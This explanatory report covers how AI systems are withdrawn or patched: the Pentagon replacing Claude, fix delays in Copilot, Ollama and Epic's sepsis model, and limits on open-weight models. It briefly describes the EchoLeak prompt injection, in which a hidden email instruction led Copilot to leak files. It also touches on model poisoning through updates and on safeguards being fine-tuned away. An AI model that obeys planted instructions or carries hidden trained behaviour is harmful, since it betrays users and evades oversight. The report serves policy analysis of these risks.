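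Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

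The announcement came 220 days, or just over seven months, after the order of 27 February. Hegseth's six-month deadline expired on 27 August, so the announcement was 39 days late. Counted from a memo dated 6 March, removal took 213 days, 33 more than the 180 allowed. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, says the announcement came eight months after the designation, which overstates the gap by about a month.

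These figures measure the time to an announcement, and the Pentagon may have stopped using Claude slightly earlier. However, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that it was still using Claude the week before the announcement, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. The reason for the delay past August is not clear, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report.

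Michael's account of Maven is hard to reconcile with that of the BBC's sources. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven and as widely used until around the end of September. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it difficult to remove quickly.

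Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have changed the model behind Maven's main functions by the summer while some units kept using Claude in older workflows or through other tools. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as a success, and he told reporters that it had "been great". The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some of them anonymous, who may not have known the latest state of every system. Neither side has produced usage logs, which would settle whether Claude was still in use.

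Michael's figure of 90% is also hard to interpret, because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. In the March memo, Davies had ordered units to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network, but in October the official said only that the department had stopped using them. That statement could be true even if an unused copy of the weights remained, or a workflow still named Claude.

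### What took the time

Changing the model itself was the quick part of the removal, taking minutes according to Scientific American. A source close to Palantir told the magazine, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones."

The workflows take longer because somebody has adjusted each prompt to suit one model. For example, a prompt might get Claude to return a plain list of map coordinates, which another program reads. If the new model adds a sentence of explanation above the list, that program may fail, and somebody has to notice, rewrite the prompt and test it again. At the Pentagon, developers also had to do this without Claude Code, the tool they had used to build many of the workflows.

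The number of such workflows is uncertain. Kahn told Scientific American in March that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, in a few tightly controlled places, on top of existing software and with no connection to weapons. But Reuters' sources described developers who had their own agents. Kahn and the sources may have been describing different networks.

Any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Saunders had forecast 12 to 18 months, but Michael said 90% of the work had moved after 195 days, about six and a half months. Officials may have hurried the approvals, and Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked. It may also have helped that some surrounding systems already had approval, so only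 the new model needed checking. Neither Michael nor the other officials gave approval dates for individual systems, so we can't tell how much of the 195 days was spent on certification.

Users then had to learn the new models' faults. People who have spent months with Claude know which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, slightly raising the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. This suggests the users adapted, but he gave no figures on errors or lost time, and the March complaints about Grok came from people closer to the work than he was.

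The lawsuits did not legally prevent removal. When Lin suspended the orders in March, she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The Washington appeals court, hearing a separate challenge under a different statute, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation in that case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But uncertainty about the outcome gave people a reason to wait. Reuters found contractors wondering whether to dismantle their Claude systems in a way that would let them return quickly. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, ten days before the announcement that use had ended. Michael had promised before the ruling to finish by the end of September, so the ruling may not explain the timing.

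Swapping the model takes minutes, so it accounts for very little of the seven months. Cutting off access can also be much faster than replacing the work a model does. Civilian agencies blocked Anthropic's products within days of the same order, though they had probably built less on them. The Pentagon could presumably have turned off its copies as quickly if it had been willing to lose what they did. It wasn't willing to in the middle of a war, and Hegseth's announcement told Anthropic to keep supplying the model in the meantime. The seven months therefore measure how long the Pentagon took to do without Claude while carrying on its work, and are a poor guide to how fast it could have stopped a model that was causing harm.

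From March onwards, rebuilding, recertification, retraining and reluctance overlapped, and no published record shows how many days each added. Accounts also differ on when Claude was removed from Maven. If Michael is right, work on Maven, the deepest integration, was finished months early, and the last tenth of the work was in systems he did not name. If Claude was still running in Maven in late September, rebuilding Maven may well have determined how long the removal took. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

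### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The Pentagon's stated reason for the ban was that Anthropic might interfere with its operations. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to do so.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, wrote in a sworn statement that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" (quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). He said the company's staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model, and could not see what military users typed. Anthropic could supply an update only if both the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved it.

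Lin's order gives more technical detail. Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no access to it afterwards. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before it goes into use. The military version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The two disputed restrictions on use were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

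Much of this comes from an Anthropic employee, who had good reason to play down the company's control. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the machines and were well placed to contradict him, and they did not. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported that a government lawyer at a March hearing did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access after deployment. Michael's next statement to the court, dated 24 March, no longer included the claim about shutting Claude off.

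Ramasamy's statement covers only models on the Pentagon's national security systems. Anthropic has far more control over the models its ordinary commercial customers use, and in June it disabled Fable 5 for all of them within hours. Some government users have also relied on the commercial version of Claude. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

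The Pentagon's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future update before delivering it, which they called model poisoning. This was the Pentagon's remaining worry. Lin was not persuaded, because she found nothing in the Pentagon's records to explain why its own tests would miss such tampering. She also pointed out that many other software suppliers could do the same. On 27 August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

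The worry is more reasonable than the one about a remote kill switch, whatever the Pentagon's motives for raising it. Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions could get past the Pentagon's tests. The Pentagon could refuse a suspicious update and keep the version it had, but that version would soon be out of date. At a hearing in May, appeals court judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether they considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because the two would be totally different. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that he was ready to set aside the concern about a real-time kill switch.

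Katsas later wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one. He relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Such restrictions are in the weights, so they remain when the Pentagon installs the weights on an isolated network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, and that the court found that the company's training and possible updates were enough. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

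Because these networks are isolated, Anthropic can neither disable Claude on them nor repair it there. If someone found a dangerous fault in the installed version, Anthropic could train a corrected model and hand it over, but the cloud provider and the Pentagon would have to test and install it. The faulty version would keep answering in the meantime unless they switched it off.

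## How long do fixes take to reach systems that other people run?

A fix can take weeks or months to reach a system that its developer does not run, and some operators never install it. In ordinary business software, about a third of known cases of an actively exploited flaw are still unfixed four weeks after the official warning. Most hospital groups using one vendor's sepsis-prediction model were still on the old version two and a half years after the vendor replaced it. These examples are only analogies, since neither concerns a language model. The best direct evidence comes from internet scans of Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Very few people who leave Ollama servers open to the internet seem to update them.

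After somebody discovers a fault, the developer writes a fix and tells the operators, who test it, get approval for it and install it. Somebody then has to confirm that it worked. A developer that hosts its own system does all of this once. When other organisations run the system, each has to test, approve, install and check the fix separately, and the developer can do little to hurry them, as with Claude on the Pentagon's isolated networks.

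### EchoLeak, a flaw fixed on the vendor's servers

In January 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how it worked. An attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot read the email in the background, without the victim clicking on anything, and followed the instructions. It then pulled sensitive material out of internal files and hid where the instructions had come from.

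Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the fix was very slow, partly because the attack was so new that it took time to find and brief the right teams.

Once the final fix was ready, customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft applied it automatically to every affected product, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. The company issued a security notice only for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, and said nobody had exploited the flaw.

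The whole delay therefore came before the release. Copilot's customers could not shorten it, because Aim kept the flaw secret until Microsoft had finished.

### Telling operators about a fix

Operators who patch their own systems have to hear about a fix and realise that it matters. Ollama 0.17.1, released on 25 February 2026, fixed a flaw that let a stranger read parts of a server's memory by sending three requests. The memory could contain other users' conversations and access keys for other services. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* reports that the release notes did not describe the update as a security fix. MITRE, which assigns public reference numbers to software flaws, did not respond for two months when asked to assign one.

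Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, announced it on 5 May in *Bleeding Llama* (2026), 69 days after the fix came out. Keeping quiet until then may have helped a little, since it gave attackers no hint of the flaw. But operators who install only security updates had no reason to install this one for almost ten weeks.

Automatic updates would normally avoid this problem. However, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's automatic updater because the updater itself had unpatched flaws.

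It can also be hard to find out whom to warn. Over 293 days, the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the researchers could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. Many of the rest were on home or telecoms connections, where a security team may see the server but have no contract with its owner or legal authority over it.

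Nobody is sure how many operators there are. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 21,100 servers on a single day in September 2025, while Cyera estimated about 300,000 in May 2026. The counts differ partly because they cover different periods, and servers appear and disappear quickly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, found an average of 13,254 addresses a day but 152,137 over a year. About 6% of the addresses changed each day, so a single round of warnings would soon be out of date.

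Xu and colleagues suggest asking cloud companies to warn customers who run open Ollama servers. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations in the paper's survey. These companies can detect such servers on their networks and know who pays for them, which Ollama's developers generally don't know.

### Why a hospital cannot just install the new version

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a statistical formula, so its history is only an analogy for language models. It does show how a fix spreads when each customer has to adopt the replacement separately.

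Outside researchers took about three years to expose the fault. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model missed two-thirds of those with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic disputed the findings but later overhauled the model. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic also switched to an internationally agreed definition of sepsis.

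Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. By May 2025, 78 healthcare organisations were using it and 125 were still using the first version, according to company figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Three months later, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

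The new version needed a lot of work from each hospital. Dutta and colleagues report that staff at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records and trained it on about 250,000 past patient visits. Then, from March to August 2024, they ran it silently, storing its scores without showing them to doctors. The silent test began 16 months after Epic's release, and the group had not yet decided whether to use the model in care.

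Four other hospital systems did switch. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions there. Oregon Health & Science University started using the new version in August 2023, about ten months after its release. The University of Michigan, whose researchers had exposed the first model's faults, started in November 2024, two years after the release and nearly three and a half years after their study.

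The delay mattered because the new version was better at all four sites. Random scores would rank a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 50% of the time. The old version did so 65% to 84% of the time, depending on the site, and the new version did so 82% to 92% of the time.

But the hospitals had good reason to test it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait for a score of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Customers rarely have to retrain a language model before using a new version, so they should be able to move faster than these hospitals, though they may still have to retest their prompts.

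Neither group of researchers asked why so many organisations stayed with the first version. Some may have lacked the staff for local training, and others may have been satisfied with what they had.

### Getting the fix installed

Even a routine security update, which needs no local training, can take weeks to install. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to patch a flaw fully in that period was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. SecurityWeek also reports that organisations patched only 26% of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit, down from 38%.

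The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion patching records across four editions of Verizon's report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses them to track the share of cases still open each week after a flaw joined the government list. After 28 days, 35% were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of closing soon. Yet the median time from detecting a case to closing it was only nine days.

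These figures measure different things, so they can both be right. A company that repairs 950 of its 1,000 affected machines has closed 95% of its cases but hasn't fully patched the flaw. The nine-day figure is counted from when the company detects the problem, which may be long after the flaw was added to the list, and it probably leaves out open cases.

Abbasi blames the slowdown on the number of cases, which grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Verizon's analysts suggested there may be a limit to how fast organisations can patch while people still have to sort the warnings, wait for a maintenance slot and approve each change. Qualys sells tools for automating this work, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

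Xu and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for language models. They scanned the internet for Ollama servers every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days when the collection failed, and checked which version each server was running. For each of five security flaws, they listed the addresses running a version too old to include the fix, then checked those addresses again on the last day.

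Only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses had moved to a repaired version, depending on the flaw. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest were still running an old version. The upgrade figures count the addresses that disappeared, so the rate among those that stayed online must have been higher, but no more than about 8%.

The share of servers running software too old to include the fix for one flaw, which let people bypass the login check, fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Most of that fall came from old servers going offline and new ones arriving with newer software, rather than from operators patching existing servers. The share too old to include the fix for Probllama, an older and more serious flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server, rose from 7.9% to 9.3% over the year because many servers were running a version from 2024.

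The true patching rate is probably higher than the survey suggests. Xu and colleagues tracked internet addresses, so a cloud server rebuilt with new software at a new address counted as one departure and one arrival rather than as a patch. They also sampled only servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and the owners of these may be less careful than a company that keeps its model behind a firewall.

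All five flaws were in Ollama, so operators could fix them without changing the model weights. Replacing faulty weights might take longer because it would require extra testing.

### Checking that the fix arrived

Microsoft could check its own servers after repairing EchoLeak, but Ollama's developers can't check their users' machines. Outsiders can read the version number of an exposed Ollama server, but not of a properly protected one. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that organisations use tools to look for vulnerabilities in the software their AI systems depend on. Such a check would find an outdated copy of Ollama, but Ollama's developers would hear about it only if the organisation told them.

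Medical devices have a more formal system. In the United States, recalling a faulty device can mean repairing it on site, and the recall stays open until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally ends it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

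At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls (59%) were still open, and 20 had been open for more than three years. This doesn't mean that 59% of the faulty devices were still in use. Some recalls may have started only recently, and others may have reached nearly every hospital without the FDA closing the file. The study also leaves out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, which may well include the easiest fixes. It is another analogy, since its sample covers AI-enabled devices in general rather than language models specifically. Still, it suggests that confirming a fix can take years even when the law requires someone to track it.

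### Adding up the exposure

To compare a fast fix with a slow or incomplete one, we can add up how much people go on using the faulty version. Let s(t) be the share of use still on that version t days after the fix comes out. Exposure up to day T is the area under this curve:

E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

Exposure is measured in days of full use. An exposure of 10 means the faulty version was used as much as if everyone had kept it for 10 days.

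If a fix reaches everyone after one day, its exposure is 1. If a fix has a half-life of 30 days, half of the remaining use moves to the fixed version every 30 days. The share of use still on the unfixed version after t days is then s(t) = 2^(−t/30), and the exposure is the area under this curve, 30 ÷ ln 2, or about 43 days, which is also the mean delay. If four-fifths of operators install a fix after one day and the others never do, and all operators use the system equally, exposure grows by 0.2 every day after the first for as long as people use the system.

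| Time since the fix came out | Everyone installs after 1 day | 30-day half-life | A fifth never install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| 90 days | 1 | 37.9 | 18.8 |
| 1 year | 1 | 43.3 | 73.8 |
| 2 years | 1 | 43.3 | 146.8 |

*Exposure in days of full use. All numbers are illustrative.*

For the first seven months, the fix that a fifth of operators ignore results in less total exposure than the one with a 30-day half-life. After that it results in more, and the gap keeps growing. Halving the half-life would save an average of about 22 days of exposure per operator, but only once, while persuading half of the holdouts to install the other fix would save about 36 days every year.

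The 43 days here is a mean, and it matches Verizon's median only by coincidence. Real patching doesn't follow a smooth half-life curve, on which a median delay of 43 days would give a mean of about 62 days. In Abbasi's data, organisations closed 65% of cases within 28 days, more than a 30-day half-life would predict, but the 9% that stayed open would add about 33 days of exposure a year.

Measured from discovery, a service that its provider patches centrally can stay exposed longer than systems whose operators must install the fix themselves. All of Microsoft's Copilot customers were exposed to EchoLeak for about 150 days, even though the final fix needed no action from them. If a developer wrote a fix in a week and half of the remaining unpatched systems installed it every 30 days, the average exposure would be only about 50 days.

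Exposure measures the use of a faulty system, and the harm from each day of it can vary a lot. Few people knew about EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it. Once a patch is published, however, attackers can study it to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A day of exposure after an announcement may therefore be more dangerous than a day before it.

The developer of an API-only service can stop exposure from growing by retiring the faulty version, which also moves customers who had pinned that version off it. If operators hold their own copies, exposure keeps growing until every operator has installed the fix or stopped using the system.

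## What can still be done about an open-weight model after release?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall, update or switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. Other parties still have some control. A hosting site can make new copies harder to find, a cloud company can refuse to run the model, and a government can ban purchases of it or restrict the chips that the largest models need. Each measure affects only some users, and none reliably stops a small model already on someone's laptop.

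### What the developer loses with each download

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025 and could not take back. By the time of the paper, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

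Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer loses all its usual controls over each downloaded copy, from monitoring to retirement.

Without usage records, the developer may never learn that there is anything to contain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggests looking for indirect signs. A developer could study how people abuse similar hosted models, or examine the altered versions of its model that people publish. Neither method would reveal misuse by someone who runs the model privately and publishes nothing.

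Models fine-tuned from a base model can inherit its faults. Suppose a base model tends to follow malicious instructions hidden in documents. If one company fine-tunes it for legal work and another for customer service, both products may have the same weakness, and an attacker who discovers it in one can try it on the other. Tse and colleagues warn that such failures may happen together when many applications rely on a few base models. Repairing the base model doesn't repair the products, because each company still has to download the new version and repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

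A derivative can also be more dangerous than the original. Toh and Jain argue that safety tests of a published model are weak evidence of how safe its derivatives are, because the people who modify the model can remove its protections. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Only one skilled team needs to do this for a given model, since everyone else can download the result.

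Some developers delay release because it is irreversible. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have withdrawn the model at any point before it published the weights. After publication, other people control most of the remaining measures.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it reaches | What it misses |
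|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a hosting site | The site, or whoever uploaded the weights | New downloads from that site | Existing copies and copies on other sites |
| Refusal to run the model | Cloud companies and gateways | Their own customers | People with their own machines, and customers of other hosts |
| Licence terms | The developer, through the courts | Companies that want to avoid legal trouble | Anonymous users, and anyone out of the courts' reach |
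| App or website ban | Governments, app stores and network managers | The developer's hosted service | Downloaded weights |
| Procurement ban | Governments and other large buyers | Their own systems and suppliers | Everyone else |
| Limits on hardware | Governments, chip makers and data centres | Large models, and smaller ones running at scale | Models small enough for ordinary computers |

### Taking weights off hosting sites

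Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites can delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, who may not know where else to look. But a determined person can find a copy uploaded elsewhere, or may already have one.

When a developer withdraws an open-weight model, other people can quickly put it back online. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again. The original release had a permissive licence, so the people who reposted it had some reason to think they were allowed to.

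In August, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years. Runway gave no public explanation. The deletion mainly affected people whose programs fetched the model from Runway's page, because those programs stopped working until their developers pointed them to another copy. Users soon uploaded replacements, and anyone who had saved the files could keep using the model.

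Microsoft removed its model much sooner after release than Runway did, but people were eager to try it and had copied it within a day. Removal still has some value after that, because it keeps the model from people who would have found it only on the official page and gives careful companies a sign that something may be wrong.

Hosting sites could also look for re-uploaded copies. They can recognise an exact copy by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method doesn't find derivatives. Researchers are working on ways to infer which base model a derivative came from, and on watermarks that remain in altered weights. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both with some effort. Even a perfect detector would find only publicly posted copies.

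### Cloud companies and licence terms

Deleting a model's download page doesn't affect companies that already run the model as a paid service. They have to decide separately whether to stop, and many people depend on them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in American requests to the gateway OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter and the hosts behind it could cut off all of this use without needing access to users' computers.

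Nearly all the hosts would have to take part, though. They have the same weights, so a customer refused by one can often move to another by changing an address and an access key. Cloud companies also rent out computing power on which customers can run a model themselves. To refuse those customers, a cloud company would have to find out what they are running. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who run models on private machines, so nobody knows what share of all use the hosts could stop.

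A developer can also write limits on use into the licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes several weaknesses in this approach. Courts may find that copyright doesn't protect model weights, which would undermine a licence based on copyright. Some scholars argue that a company that passes the model on has no duty to enforce the limits, and that the developer can't sue the next user for breaking them. The developer also has to discover a violation before it can enforce the limits, which is difficult without usage records.

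Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but a report by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group, alleged that China's military had turned Llama into an intelligence and decision-making tool called ChatBIT (cited in House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2024). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the allegation as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce. Even if Meta had won a lawsuit, it would have had no technical way to delete the copy.

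Many developers don't try to limit use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 307 of the top 500 models, or 61.4%, have permissive licences. The most common, Apache 2.0, grants rights so broad that they rule out restrictions on what people do with the model.

Licences probably work best on ordinary businesses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* predicts that private companies will comply because breaking the terms would expose them to legal risk. A licence could therefore keep a model out of a bank's product but do little to stop a criminal from using it. Tse and colleagues note that people who re-upload derivatives don't reliably carry over the original restrictions, so even a law-abiding user may not know they exist.

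### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 both as open weights and through its own app and website. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February after the privacy regulator raised concerns. Koreans who already had the app could still use it, and new downloads resumed in late April.

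Throughout this time, people in both countries could still download the weights. However, the regulators were concerned about personal data going to DeepSeek, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer needn't send the company any. Blocking only the app was therefore a reasonable response to the privacy problem, but it would have done nothing about a dangerous ability in the model itself.

American agencies blocked DeepSeek's service on their own networks. The Department of Agriculture did so on 28 January 2025 and had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek by June, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The Department of Transportation at first had some trouble finding every web address to block. Such a block also can't detect a supplier's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on the supplier's own servers, because the traffic never goes to DeepSeek.

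In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to close that gap by ordering civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The removal requirement also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order exempts national security systems, which come under separate authorities.

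DHS feared that prompts typed into DeepSeek's applications would reach the Chinese government, which is a problem with the hosted service. It also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws, which could affect private copies too. But the research it cited for this warning had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are weak evidence of flaws in the weights.

The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether their products contain DeepSeek, and that this inquiry must cover their subcontractors. They have three business days to report anything they find. Finding DeepSeek could be hard for a company that bought a finished product. For example, its supplier may have fine-tuned a model from a small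 developer that had built it from DeepSeek's weights and renamed it.

The order is dated 24 July, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the DHS secretary's letter to 26 June. DHS made the order public on 19 October. Contractors that learned of it only then could otherwise have started searching almost three months earlier. In the meantime, DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic and watch for data leaving their systems. Agencies could ask for exceptions, for instance if removal would stop them from carrying out a critical task.

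### Chinese models in American companies

The DeepSeek order covers one developer and one group of buyers. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on the wider use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that such models are widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track.

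The committees looked closely at three companies. Airbnb used models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Cursor, a coding tool, had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The companies told the committees they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, though the committees didn't work out what it costs companies to run models themselves.

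The chairs compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to replace it. The chairs expect removing Chinese models to take years too, and to cost taxpayers billions of dollars, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

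The comparison with Huawei helps explain how companies come to depend on a cheap product, but it is less useful for understanding removal. A phone company has to buy new equipment and send people out to install it, whereas a company can install a different model in minutes and spend its time on the surrounding software, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. Chinese models can be harder to find, though, because they may be inside another company's product under a new name, while an inspector can identify a Huawei antenna by its label.

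Cursor's customers who know that Composer 2 came from Kimi can switch to another model. Removing Kimi is more work for Cursor itself, which would have to repeat its fine-tuning on a new base model. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, but it has not announced a date for doing so.

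The size of the risk to be contained is disputed. The chairs warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren finds this "a bit handwavy" and suspects that it is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks the hashes of model files. A hash check would reveal tampering after a file's publication, but not a hidden fault that the developer had trained into the model. DoorDash would have to rely on its other precautions to limit the damage from such a fault.

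Many of the 12 recommendations rely on the government's power as a buyer. The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bans on federal purchases wouldn't stop Airbnb from using an Alibaba model to answer customers' questions. The chairs also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, which Uren considers their best idea. The programme could give companies that no ban covers a reason to switch.

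An open-weight model's old weights would remain available even if its developer released a new version. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million by April, though the number of copies still in use is unknown.

### Why a very large model is easier to restrict

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is roughly

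M = N × b ÷ 8

where N is the number of weights in billions and b is the number of bits that store each one. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits. Users can compress them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory to a quarter and usually makes the model slightly worse.

| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
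| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A workstation with one 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with at least seven such chips |

*Approximate figures for the weights alone. Running the model takes some extra memory.*

Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others. Millions of people can run the smallest models at home. The largest need expensive equipment, usually in a data centre, whose owner a government can order to stop running them.

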